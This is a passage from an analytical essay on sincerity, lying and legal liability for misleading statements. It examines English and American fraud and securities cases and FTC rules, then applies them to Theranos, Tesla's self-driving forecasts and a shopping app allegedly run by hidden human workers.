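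The woman he had criticised then pointed out that if people blame only conscious deception, they reward those who can conveniently forget what they know. Another reader gave three reasons to still blame conscious deception more heavily. Conscious liars can put more thought into a deception. They also approve of lying in that situation, so pointing it out will not stop them. Finally, unconscious deception is very hard to tell from an innocent mistake, so anyone who punished it would punish many innocent people. The woman doubted the second reason, because people who have unconsciously misled others usually go on doing so after being told.

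People who mislead others can be blamed for it even if a narrow definition of lying doesn't count them as liars. Clifford says in the same passage that the shipowner was sincere and that he was guilty of his passengers' deaths, without calling him a liar.

Some writers still prefer a wide definition of lying, based on a pattern of behaviour rather than a state of mind. *on lies and liars* treats calling someone a liar on a subject as a prediction that listening to them about it will make one's beliefs less accurate. A commenter asked who is supposed to be able to predict this. If listeners can, they will discount what they hear and won't be misled. If the speaker can, nobody can lie inadvertently, though the definition was meant to allow for that. Perhaps it could be anyone who has compared the speaker's past claims with the results, which most listeners have not done. The prediction would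 then be useful, but any honest forecaster with a bad method would count as a liar.

Alexander later extended his defence of the narrow sense to the news media. In *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*, he considers claims that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen. One group pointed to a sudden jump in Joe Biden's votes in Milwaukee in the middle of the night. The jump was real but had an innocent explanation. Alexander thinks the group reached a false conclusion without making anything up. Soares, who cites the same line of argument, warns that people who watch only for fabrication will miss most of the harm.

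If a critic calls the founder a liar, she can truthfully answer that she believed everything she said, and the discussion will turn to her state of mind, about which he has little evidence. If he says instead that half the investors who heard her sentence misunderstood it, and that this half gave nearly all the money it raised, she has to answer with facts about the investors.

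## When does the law hold a sincere speaker liable?

An investor who lost money because of the founder's pitch can sue her, but evidence that half the audience misunderstood a sentence is not enough. His complaint must fall under a legal rule, and which rule applies depends on whether she misstated a fact about the battery, gave a mistaken opinion, or misdescribed what she wanted the money for. British and American judges have developed separate rules for these cases since the 1880s, and her sincerity protects her much better under some than under others.

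The rules also require different degrees of fault. Lawyers distinguish several grades, which look like this for a founder whose ten-year claim is false:

| Grade of fault | The founder's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | She makes the claim in order to cheat her investors |
| Knowledge | She knows the claim is false, though she hopes to pay everyone back |
| Recklessness | She does not care whether the claim is true |
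| Negligence | She believes the claim, but a careful person would have checked it |
| None | She believes the claim after proper tests, and is wrong |

Fraud requires one of the first three grades, and lawyers call this state of mind scienter. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly running a serious risk, but in the English law of fraud it means indifference to whether one's statement is true. About a century later, Frankfurt took almost exactly this indifference to be the essence of bullshit.

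### The right to use steam

In February 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth and Devonport published a prospectus to attract shareholders. It said that under a special Act of Parliament the company had "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power" instead of horses. But the Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused its consent for most of the tramways, the company collapsed, and Peek sued five directors for deceit, the civil claim for fraud.

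The trial judge believed the directors and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because it thought the directors had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords then reversed the Court of Appeal in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell, who gave the fullest judgment, said that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He thought the third case was an example of the second, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true cannot really believe it. So the directors had a defence if they honestly believed what they said.

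Herschell thought the Court of Appeal had confused two kinds of carelessness. One of its judges had treated a statement made "without care whether it is true or false" as the same as one made without reasonable grounds. But a director can care whether a prospectus is accurate and still do a poor job of checking it. Briciu drew much the same distinction, between indifference and carelessness, in a 2021 article on bullshit. On Herschell's test, Frankfurt's bullshitter commits fraud if people lose money by relying on his false claims, but Moberger's sincere astrologer does not.

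His main reason was that earlier judges had always required dishonesty. He also feared that "blurring the distinction between carelessness and fraud" would do harm. Scott Alexander later had a similar worry about the word "lie". Lord Bramwell added that believing something without reasonable grounds is a mental failing, not a moral one, which is the opposite of what Clifford had said about his shipowner twelve years earlier.

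Yet the grounds for a belief still matter as evidence. Herschell said that nobody has to accept a man's word that he believed something, and a belief may be so baseless that a court will conclude he never held it. He therefore asked whether a reasonable man in the directors' position might have believed the statement. Wilde, a barrister who was also a director of a London tramway company, had known that consent was necessary, but he took it for granted because the Board had seen the plans, which mentioned mechanical power, and had not objected. Derry said that consent never crossed his mind when the directors issued the prospectus. Even the general who reported on the tramways to the Board wrote that the Act gave the company "authority to use mechanical power over all their system".

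Bramwell noticed that the truth would have served the directors just as well. They could have written that they had power to use steam, subject to the usual consents, which they expected to get. Peek's evidence suggested that this would have satisfied him, which makes an honest slip more plausible. The founder who keeps the sentence about three years of laboratory work is in a weaker position, because she raises much less money when investors understand that sentence.

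The directors were not wholly innocent, since all of them except Wilde had taken money from the scheme's promoters, which spared them the cost of the shares they had to hold as directors. Bramwell pointed out that the public would see respectable men apparently risking their own money and do the same. An investor who treats a speaker's own stake as proof of sincerity should therefore check who paid for it.

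Herschell also limited the defence. If he thought a speaker had "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring", he would hold that the speaker had no honest belief. Clifford's shipowner, who stifled his doubts and avoided an inspection, would probably lose the defence despite his sincerity. The self-deceived founder is a harder case. If she put off the lifetime test because she feared the result, Herschell would call her fraudulent. If, as Mele's account allows, she never noticed that she was rechecking only her bad results, she seems to have an honest belief, and the defence protects her.

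### Liable without fraud

Peek had chosen the claim that is hardest to prove. Herschell explained that a court can cancel a contract, a remedy called rescission, because of a false statement about something important, however honestly the speaker made it. The founder who ran proper tests on faulty equipment might therefore have to return her investors' money, although she has done nothing wrong. Peek had originally asked for rescission against the company but dropped it, leaving only his claim for damages against the directors.

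A speaker can also take on responsibility by giving a warranty, which is a promise that something is true. Lord FitzGerald, another of the judges, discussed an old case about a goldsmith who sold a stone as a true bezoar, a kind of stone that forms in animals' stomachs and that people thought cured poisoning. According to a note on the case, a seller who doesn't know that his goods are bad is not liable for calling them good unless he warrants them. If the founder guarantees her battery for ten years, she must pay for the ones that fail in six, whatever she believed.

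Herschell reached his conclusion "with some reluctance". He thought people who invite the public to invest should make sure their prospectus is accurate, and that there was a good case for making them liable for carelessness, but he wanted Parliament to do it. LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* notes that Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act shortly afterwards, in 1890. The Act made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they believed them on reasonable grounds. This is close to the rule the House of Lords had refused to find in the law of fraud, except that a careless director now had to compensate investors without a court finding him dishonest. *Derry v Peek* is still the leading English authority on deceit.

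### What the money was for

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), four years before the tramway decision, the English Court of Appeal considered a statement about the speakers' own intentions. A company's directors had sent out a circular asking the public to lend it money, saying that the loan would pay for work on its buildings, for horses and vans, and for developing its supply of fish. The company really needed the money to pay its debts. It owed £5,000 to its bankers, another £5,000 on a recent mortgage, and money to tradesmen. If it missed the instalments on an older mortgage of £21,500, the lender could demand the whole sum.

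The directors argued that the circular only stated an intention, and that people are not liable merely for failing to carry one out. Lord Justice Bowen answered that what a man has in mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". It is very hard to prove, but anyone who misdescribes it misstates a fact. A company may still change its plans after it borrows, because its statement of purpose has to be true only when the company makes it.

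Lord Justice Cotton accepted that the directors sincerely expected the company to do well, since they had lent it money themselves. He still held them liable for misleading people about their purpose, because a lender reasonably wants to know what a loan is for and lends more willingly if it isn't going to pay off old debts. The founder's supporters say that she really believes in her battery, but perhaps nobody has accused her of doubting it.

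The judges disagreed about the directors' state of mind. Lord Justice Fry held that they knew the statement was false. Bowen would "not say knowingly" but found them so reckless that the law treated their conduct as fraud. "Reckless" is a fair description of directors who discussed their debts and then, at the same meeting, approved a circular about horses and vans without asking whether it was true. The word still sounds odd when applied to one's own purpose, since people generally know why they are borrowing money.

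Despite Bowen's finding, *Derry v Peek* probably protects the founder who wrongly believes that she works only for the climate, because her belief about her purpose is honest. Suppose she tells investors that their money will pay for ferry batteries. If she has already decided on sports cars, she is in the position of the directors in *Edgington*. If she sincerely plans to build for ferries, and then next spring her wish for status again leads her to choose sports cars, she has broken her word but has not committed fraud.

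Bowen's judgment also suggests that palterers can be liable. He thought the circular wrongly implied that the company had no mortgage apart from the one it mentioned. He treated this implication as a false statement, and rejected that part of the claim only because the lender had not shown that the directors made it dishonestly. A founder who uses a true sentence to make investors believe in tests that never took place cannot escape liability just because the sentence is true.

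An investor must also show that the falsehood influenced him. The lender in *Edgington* admitted that he would not have lent without his mistaken belief that the loan was secured on the company's property, but the judges held that the false statement only had to be one of his reasons. In Peek's case Lord Halsbury doubted that anyone can tell which statement in a prospectus made him buy. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not say why they had picked one pair of stockings, which gives his doubt some support.

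### Hidden motives

A century later some American shareholders tried to go further and sue over motives. In 1986 a bank holding company planned a merger that would force out the holders of the last 15 per cent of a Virginia bank's shares, at $42 a share. The bank's directors urged them to vote for it and said the price was "high" and "fair". One shareholder, Sandberg, said the directors believed neither claim and had backed the merger to keep their seats on the board. A jury agreed that the directors had misled shareholders, valued the shares at $60 and awarded her the $18 difference on each.

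In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991) the U.S. Supreme Court held that directors' statements of their reasons are factual in two senses. They describe what the directors think and why they are acting, and they also describe the subject of those reasons, here the value of the shares. The directors had called $42 a share a "high" price, and people in business expect even a vague-sounding word like that to rest on facts that a court can check. The directors had also said that $42 was more than the shares' book value, but it was not once the calculation included the rise in the value of the bank's property. They had left out evidence that the bank was worth more than $60 a share as a going concern.

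The Court then considered a director whose recommendation is sound but who hides his motive or doesn't believe the recommendation himself. It held that this alone was not enough for liability under the federal rules on soliciting shareholders' votes. The Court reasoned that otherwise people could sue over nothing but the "impurities" of a director's "unclean heart", and that such lawsuits would be expensive, speculative and easy to abuse. It also thought that a plaintiff who could prove a hidden motive could usually prove that something else was false.

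This rule is consistent with *Edgington*, despite the apparent conflict, because the hidden purpose in that case determined where the lender's money went. Here, if $42 had been a high price, the shareholders would have received it whatever the directors' motives. One objection to the Court's rule is that shareholders rely on directors because directors know more than they do, as the Court itself pointed out, and a recommendation from a director protecting his job is weaker evidence that a price is fair. The best defense of the rule is practical, since courts can assess prices fairly well but are poor at judging motives.

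Sandberg lost anyway. The majority owner could have approved the merger without the minority's votes, so five of the nine justices held that the misleading statement had not caused a loss she could recover.

### "We believe"

Many companies say what they believe instead of stating facts. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, did this in its registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. It said it believed its "contract arrangements" complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued it too. The funds relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of an important fact or omits a fact needed to stop it from misleading people. Buyers don't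 have to prove intent to deceive, and the funds said they were not alleging fraud.

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference between statements of fact and opinion with the example of a chief executive who sells televisions. If she says that her televisions have the highest resolution on the market, but a competitor has released one with a higher resolution, she has made an untrue statement of fact even if she hasn't heard about it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement is still true, because she does believe it and her words allow that she may be wrong.

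The Court still left two ways to hold a sincere speaker liable. The first is that an opinion may contain a false statement of fact. If the executive says she believes her televisions are the best because they use a patented technology that competitors lack, and they don't use it, she can be liable even if she sincerely believes they are the best.

Second, a sincere opinion can mislead about its grounds. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained, an investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made some serious legal inquiry and not to be relying on "mere intuition, however sincere". If the company doesn't disclose that it never consulted a lawyer, or that its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement can mislead by omission. Lord Kenyon took a similar view in an old English case discussed in *Derry v Peek*, in which a man had assured a trader "of my own knowledge"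 that a certain lady could be trusted with credit. Kenyon thought this fraudulent because the man claimed knowledge he didn't have, but his colleagues took the words as a strong expression of opinion and did not hold him liable.

The Court said that an opinion isn't misleading just because the company knows of some fact that points the other way. According to Pillsbury's *Supreme Court to Securities Issuers*, a reasonable investor also considers how specific an opinion is, any hedges and disclaimers, and the customs of the industry. "We believe the battery will last ten years" therefore implies more testing than "we believe it will last a long time". An investor who sues must identify particular facts about what the company did or didn't do to form its opinion. One of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a contract carried a "heightened risk" under the kickback laws. The Court sent the case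 back for a lower court to decide whether the funds had a good claim about omissions.

Lawyers who write about investors' claims were pleased with the decision. Reiser and Eisenkraft (2015) open their article on *Omnicare* with a line from the sitcom *Seinfeld*, "it isn't a lie if you believe it", and say that the Court refused immunity to speakers with a "full heart but empty head". Courthouse News quotes Justice Kagan's answer to the objection that companies will stop giving opinions: if the decision "chills misleading opinions, that is all to the good".

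The decision has two limits. First, section 11 covers only registration statements. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* discusses the difficulty of applying the same test under section 10, the general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities, which, unlike section 11, requires scienter. Second, the Court extended the reasoning of *Virginia Bankshares* to people who tell the truth by accident. If the executive thinks a competitor's televisions are better, but hers are in fact the best, section 11 does not make her liable. The same reasoning would protect Sartre's prisoner, who thought he was lying when he named the cemetery. On the traditional definition both of them lied, but courts award damages for losses, and it is hard to see what an investor loses by believing a true statement.

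### Effects on consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission polices advertising, and its definition of deception is much further from the philosophers' traditional one. The FTC (1983), in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, gave three conditions:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
- Consumers who are misled are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
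- The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

None of these depends on what the advertiser believes or intends. The Commission doesn't have to find that an advertisement has misled anyone, only that it is likely to. The Commission restated this test in 2016, and an outline for advertisers by the ANA (2025) still gives it as the current rule.

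The second condition protects advertisers from absurd readings. A few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a bakery isn't liable for their mistake. If reasonable consumers can understand a claim in more than one way, though, the seller is liable for any of those meanings that is false. Suppose the founder prints "three years of laboratory work" on batteries sold to households, and half the buyers take this to mean three years of lifetime tests, as her investors did. She can't defend herself by saying that the other half understood her, or that she never thought of the other meaning.

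The seller's intentions can still count as evidence against her. If she meant people to draw a certain conclusion, the Commission will presume that the conclusion was reasonable and affected what they bought. The Commission is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. A battery that is supposed to last ten years is much harder to judge, since a buyer may need most of a decade to find out that the claim is false.

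The Commission treats opinions roughly as the Supreme Court later did in *Omnicare*. It will act on an opinion if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, if it misrepresents her qualifications or the basis for her view, or if consumers reasonably take it as a statement of fact. A completely sincere speaker can meet either of the last two conditions.

It makes sense to ignore intention when the aim is to protect future buyers. The label on the battery will mislead them whatever its author intended, and a court order to change it doesn't imply that she was dishonest. But damages for fraud can make a speaker pay for all the consequences of a false statement, and they also harm her reputation, so it is reasonable for judges to insist on proof of dishonesty first.

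### Vague sales talk

Lawyers call a claim puffery when it is too vague or exaggerated for anyone to rely on. Advertising "the battery of your dreams" is puffery, but saying that the battery "lasts ten years" is not. The FTC generally ignores claims about matters of taste and exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court contrasted "mere puffery" with a "determinate, verifiable" claim about the resolution of a television.

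Context decides the harder cases. One company advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take this literally. The FTC didn't think customers expected a literal miracle, but the advertisement also made grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, and the word "miracle" made those claims more believable. The word "high" might have been puffery on a supermarket poster, but in *Virginia Bankshares* directors with inside knowledge used it to describe a price to shareholders, so it was a claim that evidence could refute.

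Sincerity is irrelevant to this defence as well. A founder who calls her battery a miracle gets the same protection whether or not she believes it. The defence also gives speakers some reason to be vague. A founder who says her battery "reimagines the relationship between energy and time" has produced bullshit in Cohen's sense, but she is probably safer from a lawsuit than one who gives a checkable number.

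### The six founders in court

Suppose all six founders put their claim that the battery would last ten years in a document for investors and on the packaging, and people relied on it and lost money when the facts came out. The indifferent founder's battery lasts only six years. The palterer's does last ten, but her company's shares fall when investors learn that nobody ran the lifetime tests she had implied. All six also said the investors' money would pay for ferry batteries. The honest founder and the honestly mistaken one meant it, and the self-deceived founder thought she did.

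The table treats "will last ten years" as a statement of fact about the battery, though a court might see a forecast as closer to an opinion. It also applies both British and American rules to the same people, which no real court would do.

| Rule | Honest and right | Honestly mistaken | Liar | Palterer | Indifferent to truth | Self-deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud about a fact (*Derry v Peek*) | No | No | Yes | Yes, over the tests | Yes | Only if she shut her eyes on purpose |
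| Fraud about a purpose (*Edgington*) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if she believed it |
| Hidden motive alone (*Virginia Bankshares*) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cancelling the contract (rescission) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the tests | Yes | Yes |
| Careless prospectus (Act of 1890) | No | No | Yes | Probably, over the tests | Yes | Yes |
| Section 11, "it will last ten years" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the tests | Yes | Yes |
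| Section 11, "we believe it will last ten years" (*Omnicare*) | No | No | Yes | Yes, over the tests | Yes | Yes, if she left out the poor results |
| Deceptive advertising (FTC) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the tests | Yes | Yes |

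## Do people who promote new products believe their own promises?

We could say how each of the six founders would fare in court because we had invented them and knew what each one believed. With real founders, outsiders have to work this out, usually while the founder insists, often truthfully, that she believed in her product. But a pitch normally mixes forecasts of what the product will do, claims about what it already does, and statements of what the company is trying to achieve. Belief in the product can make the forecasts and stated aims sincere, though it can't make the founder right about what the product does today, which she can usually find out by asking her engineers.

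### One drop of blood

Elizabeth Holmes left Stanford at 19 and founded Theranos in 2003 to run fast, cheap and accurate tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. The company reached a valuation of $9 billion before it collapsed in 2018, according to Fortune's *Jury begins deliberations in fraud trial of Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes* (2021). Prosecutors charged Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and for years her romantic partner, with defrauding investors and patients.

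According to the *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples, but its own machine, the Edison, only ever ran twelve of them. The company ran other tests on machines that it bought from outside manufacturers and sometimes modified. It began testing in Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013, then sold shares to one group of investors late that year and to another in 2014.

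| What investors heard or understood | What the evidence showed | Could belief in the technology excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos runs its tests on its own machines | It ran many on other companies' machines | No |
| The machine in this room is testing your blood | The machine was running a "null protocol", and staff secretly ran some samples elsewhere | No |
| Drug companies have validated the technology | Holmes put their logos on the reports herself, without permission | No |
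| Theranos has earned $200 million from the Defense Department | It had no revenue at all in 2012 or 2013 | No |
| The partnership with Walgreens is growing | It was shrinking | No |
| The tests are accurate | The Edison repeatedly failed quality checks | Perhaps, if she explained the failures away |
| Theranos will make a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015 | Its total income that year was under $2 million | Perhaps, but she knew how little cash it had |

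Only the last row is a forecast, and even there Holmes left out how little cash the company had. In November 2013 Balwani told her that it had $15 million. It was spending up to $2 million a week, and at that rate the money would last less than eight weeks. A founder in that position can sincerely expect large profits, but investors would assume the forecast came from a company with a working business.

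Holmes is more likely to have been sincerely wrong about accuracy than about her other claims. Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director in 2016, told her that the Edisons seemed never to have worked properly, and she blamed the laboratory's controls instead of the machines. The battery founder who suspects her test equipment whenever a cell dies does much the same. But Holmes had less excuse, because employees had been warning her for years.

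Her statements about the military come closer to paltering. On a recorded call in December 2013, she told investors that Theranos was doing "a lot of work" for the military's special operations command, on missions in remote places. The company had explored with the Defense Department whether soldiers could use the Edison in combat, so "a lot of work" might be true on a generous reading. But several investors came to believe that the military was already using the device. General James Mattis testified that the military never put the Edison into the field.

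### "She believed in this technology"

At the end of the trial in 2021, Holmes's lawyer Kevin Downey argued that criminals cash out at the first sign of trouble, whereas she had stayed until the company failed. BuzzFeed News' *Elizabeth Holmes Could Have Fled The Sinking Ship Of Theranos* reports his explanation, "Because she believed in this technology", and his argument that her claims about the devices were aspirational. Downey also pointed out that she had not sold her shares while they were worth something. She gave up a fortune by keeping them, which is good evidence that she believed in the future of Theranos. But it doesn't suggest that she believed Pfizer had approved a report to which she had added Pfizer's logo.

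The prosecutor, John Bostic, accepted that people at Theranos had worked hard, but argued that Holmes committed fraud because she was "desperate for the company to succeed". On his account, her belief in the company was a motive for lying about it. He added that "a lie is a lie at the moment that it's made", even if the speaker means to make it true later.

According to Telecare Aware's *Theranos, The Trial of Elizabeth Holmes closes, ch. 15*, Judge Edward Davila allowed the jury to take into account any "good faith belief" on Holmes's part that what she said was true. That is narrower than a belief in the technology. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, makes the difference explicit in its model jury instruction, *Good-Faith Defense*. It says that an honest opinion cannot be fraudulent, even if it is mistaken or careless, but that honestly believing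 a business will succeed is no defence for someone who meant to deceive people with statements she knew were false. The instruction didn't govern Holmes's trial in California, but it directly answers Downey's argument.

Before the trial, in his *Order re: Motions in Limine* (2021), Davila also shared Holmes's concern that evidence about voided blood tests could lead jurors to convict her for carelessly failing to discover problems in the laboratory, rather than for knowingly misleading anyone.

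In January 2022 the jury reached a mixed verdict. A second jury convicted Balwani of everything later that year.

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors who bought in 2013 | Jury could not agree | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors who bought in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
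| Four charges of fraud involving patients | Not guilty on three; prosecutors dropped one | Guilty |

The patients had suffered harm. One received a false positive HIV result, and another wrong results about her pregnancy. But Robert Weisberg, a criminal law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Bob Weisberg on Guilty Verdict for Theranos Founder Elizabeth Holmes* (2022), thought jurors were probably sceptical because patients and doctors had mostly relied on general advertising or heard Holmes's claims second-hand. The patients' charges also concerned the quality of the tests, and she might have been honestly mistaken about that. The jurors' doubts may have had more to do with her distance from the patients, since the evidence linked Balwani directly to the inaccurate results and the advertisements.

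One juror, Wayne Kaatz, told Good Morning America afterwards that the jurors respected Holmes's belief in her technology, and added, "we still believe she believes in it." He had voted to convict her even on the three charges that divided the jury. So he accepted the defence's main claim about her state of mind and still thought she was guilty.

Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. Holmes asked to stay out of prison during her appeal, partly because she thought Davila had wrongly admitted evidence about the accuracy of the tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Release Pending Appeal* (2023) says that several of her false statements "do not turn on whether the technology worked or not". These were about the company's finances, other companies' machines, Walgreens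 and the drug companies.

The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in February 2025, and in December it amended its opinion and refused to rehear the case. It agreed with Holmes on one point, that parts of Das's testimony were expert opinion, which the trial court should have vetted first. But it called the error harmless, because other employees had described the same problems and the prosecutors did not need Das to prove Holmes's other false statements. The result therefore did not depend on the one question on which Holmes might have been sincerely wrong.

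### Ten years of "next year"

Holmes's case was mostly about present facts, while the argument over Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, is mostly about forecasts. Since 2016 Tesla has sold an option called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. Musk has repeatedly said that the cars will soon need no driver.

Several sources list the dates Elon Musk has predicted for Tesla. Hudson Labs (2026) tabulates 151 of his public predictions about the company since 2019. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* and CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* cover earlier years, and the second follows his promise that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York.

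| Date | Forecast | Time allowed | Met on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | 24 months | No |
| January 2016 | A Tesla will be able to cross the country by itself in about two years | 24 months | No |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will make the trip by the end of 2017 | 14 months | No |
| February 2018 | Probably in three months, "six months at the outside" | 6 months | No |
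| February 2019 | Full self-driving will have all its features in 2019 | 10 months | No |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | 20 months | No |
| July 2025 | Driverless taxis for probably half the US population by the end of the year | 5 months | No |

Tesla did begin a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and the system in its customers' cars has improved a great deal. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that owners' records, the best independent data available, suggested that a Tesla could go no more than about 125 miles before its driver had to intervene. At that rate, a 2,800-mile trip from Los Angeles to New York would need about 22 interventions. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) reports that by June 2026 people were debating whether the system was in effect already driverless,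 but Hudson Labs notes that in July 2026 Tesla still described it as supervised.

Some of Tesla's claims in 2016 were about what its cars could already do. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla launched the option with a staged video and claimed that the technology already existed and only the software needed validating. Fortune also reports that a lead engineer later told a court the video was doctored at Musk's request. Musk may have been quite sure that his cars would drive themselves within two years, but that wouldn't make the video a fair record of what they could do at the time.

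Tesla also said that its cars had all the hardware they would need for full self-driving. This was a forecast, although it was phrased in the present tense. Nobody could have known it was true, because nobody had yet built a car that could drive itself everywhere. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the full self-driving option.

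### What the courts and the regulator decided

Two pension and benefit funds for employees of Oakland County, Michigan, sued Tesla and Musk over statements about the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance technology. They lost on appeal in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) explains that the judges took Musk to mean that drivers are safer with the technology than without it, not that it drives more safely than people do, because Tesla had said that it needed a "fully attentive driver".

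Car buyers sued Tesla in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) identified two statements in their complaint, a "Hardware Statement" that the cars already had the hardware to drive themselves and a "Cross-Country Statement" that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within a year. In August 2025 the court allowed some of the buyers to sue together as a class. The legal commentary *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) quotes the court's observation that Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising and reaches customers through its website, its events and Musk's Twitter account. That made it hard to show what any one buyer had seen. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit broke up the class because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, there was no proof that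 all its members had seen the same statement about hardware. The ruling doesn't settle whether the statement was false, but few people will pay for their own lawsuit over the price of a car option.

Two weeks later a court in Seoul rejected a refund claim by 88 Tesla owners. Colliander (2026), in *Domstol*, reports that the court thought the Full Self-Driving package had never promised a car that needs no human involvement, and that Tesla had already delivered some of its features.

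The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla changed its marketing, and in February 2026 the department decided not to suspend the licence. The department's view of the names need not contradict the Korean court's, because the court asked what Tesla had promised in return for the money, while the department asked what the names would lead people to think. A name can mislead buyers even if the contract doesn't promise what the name suggests.

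### What a run of missed dates shows

Missed dates don't prove that a forecaster was insincere. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55, although they had no investors to persuade. If each of Musk's seven dates had independently had an even chance of being right, the chance of missing all seven would have been 1 in 128. But the forecasts were not independent. A single mistaken belief, that only a little work remained, could have produced all of them. The seven misses are therefore strong evidence that the forecasts were biased, but a biased forecaster can be sincere.

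Musk's forecast of February 2019 is harder to defend as careful. By then 38 months had passed since he first said "two years", so the work was already taking more than one and a half times as long as he had predicted. Yet he now allowed ten months for a large part of it. Someone who had learned from his earlier forecasts would have allowed more time, or at least mentioned them to his listeners.

Tesla's own figures also gave reason for caution. In July 2016, according to Inverse, the company said it expected to need about 6 billion miles of driving before regulators worldwide approved the system. Its cars were then collecting just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, reaching the total would take about 2,000 days, or until early 2022, and more than two years even if the mileage doubled annually. Worldwide approval would come after a working car, so these figures don't refute the promise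 of a cross-country trip by the end of 2017, but they fit badly with "complete autonomy" by then.

The incentives all favoured early dates. Tesla was selling an option whose value depended on the forecast, and its share price depended partly on investors hoping the forecast would come true. *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) lists robotaxis among the high-profile promises that fell short in 2025, so the pattern had lasted a decade. Zack Davis tests for hidden intent by asking whether a mistake comes back after correction in a form that benefits the speaker, and Musk's mistaken forecasts did. On the functional account, the forecasts would count as deceptive if they persisted because buyers took them at face value. Nobody has the evidence to show that, since Musk also makes ambitious promises about things Tesla isn't selling yet.

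By 2019, Musk's record already showed that his predicted dates for self-driving were unreliable, so a buyer could doubt them without deciding whether he was sincere.

### An AI that was mostly people

The charges against Albert Saniger are different. He founded Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to use artificial intelligence to complete purchases on any website with one tap, and raised more than $40 million for it. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. They allege that the app automated effectively none of its purchases, and that hundreds of workers at a call centre in the Philippines completed them by hand. They also allege that he hid this from investors and restricted his own employees' access to the automation figures.

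According to the prosecutors, Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so Saniger may well have hoped to automate the purchases one day. That hope would be a weak defense if the allegations are true, because he told investors that the app already worked without human help except in unusual cases. A chief executive could misjudge how soon his software will improve, but he could hardly fail to notice that he was paying hundreds of people to do its job. If he kept the figures from his staff, that suggests he knew what they meant.

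There is nothing wrong with having people do the work while the software improves, provided that customers and investors know. Theranos could likewise have told its visitors that other companies' machines were testing their blood while it developed its own. Both companies would probably have raised less money if they had disclosed this.

### The best defence of optimism

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a company can help to make itself true if people believe it. Suppose that the battery founder's company has a 60 per cent chance of success if investors fund it fully and a 5 per cent chance if they don't, and that they will fund it only if they think the chance is at least 50 per cent. If she says 60 per cent and they believe her, they will fund it, and her forecast will be accurate. A forecast of 5 per cent would also be accurate, because they wouldn't fund it, but the confident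 forecast makes a good battery more likely.

William James made a similar point with a climber who can escape from a mountain only by a dangerous leap. He will probably make it if he trusts himself and fall if he hesitates, so it is sensible for him to believe he can do it. Engineers deciding whether to leave safe jobs for a new company are in a similar position, since the company will succeed only if enough of them join. Musk's defenders can say that his forecasts drew in engineers, as well as customers whose cars supplied the driving data, and that the Austin pilot might not exist without those forecasts. This is plausible, though nobody can know what would have happened with more modest forecasts.

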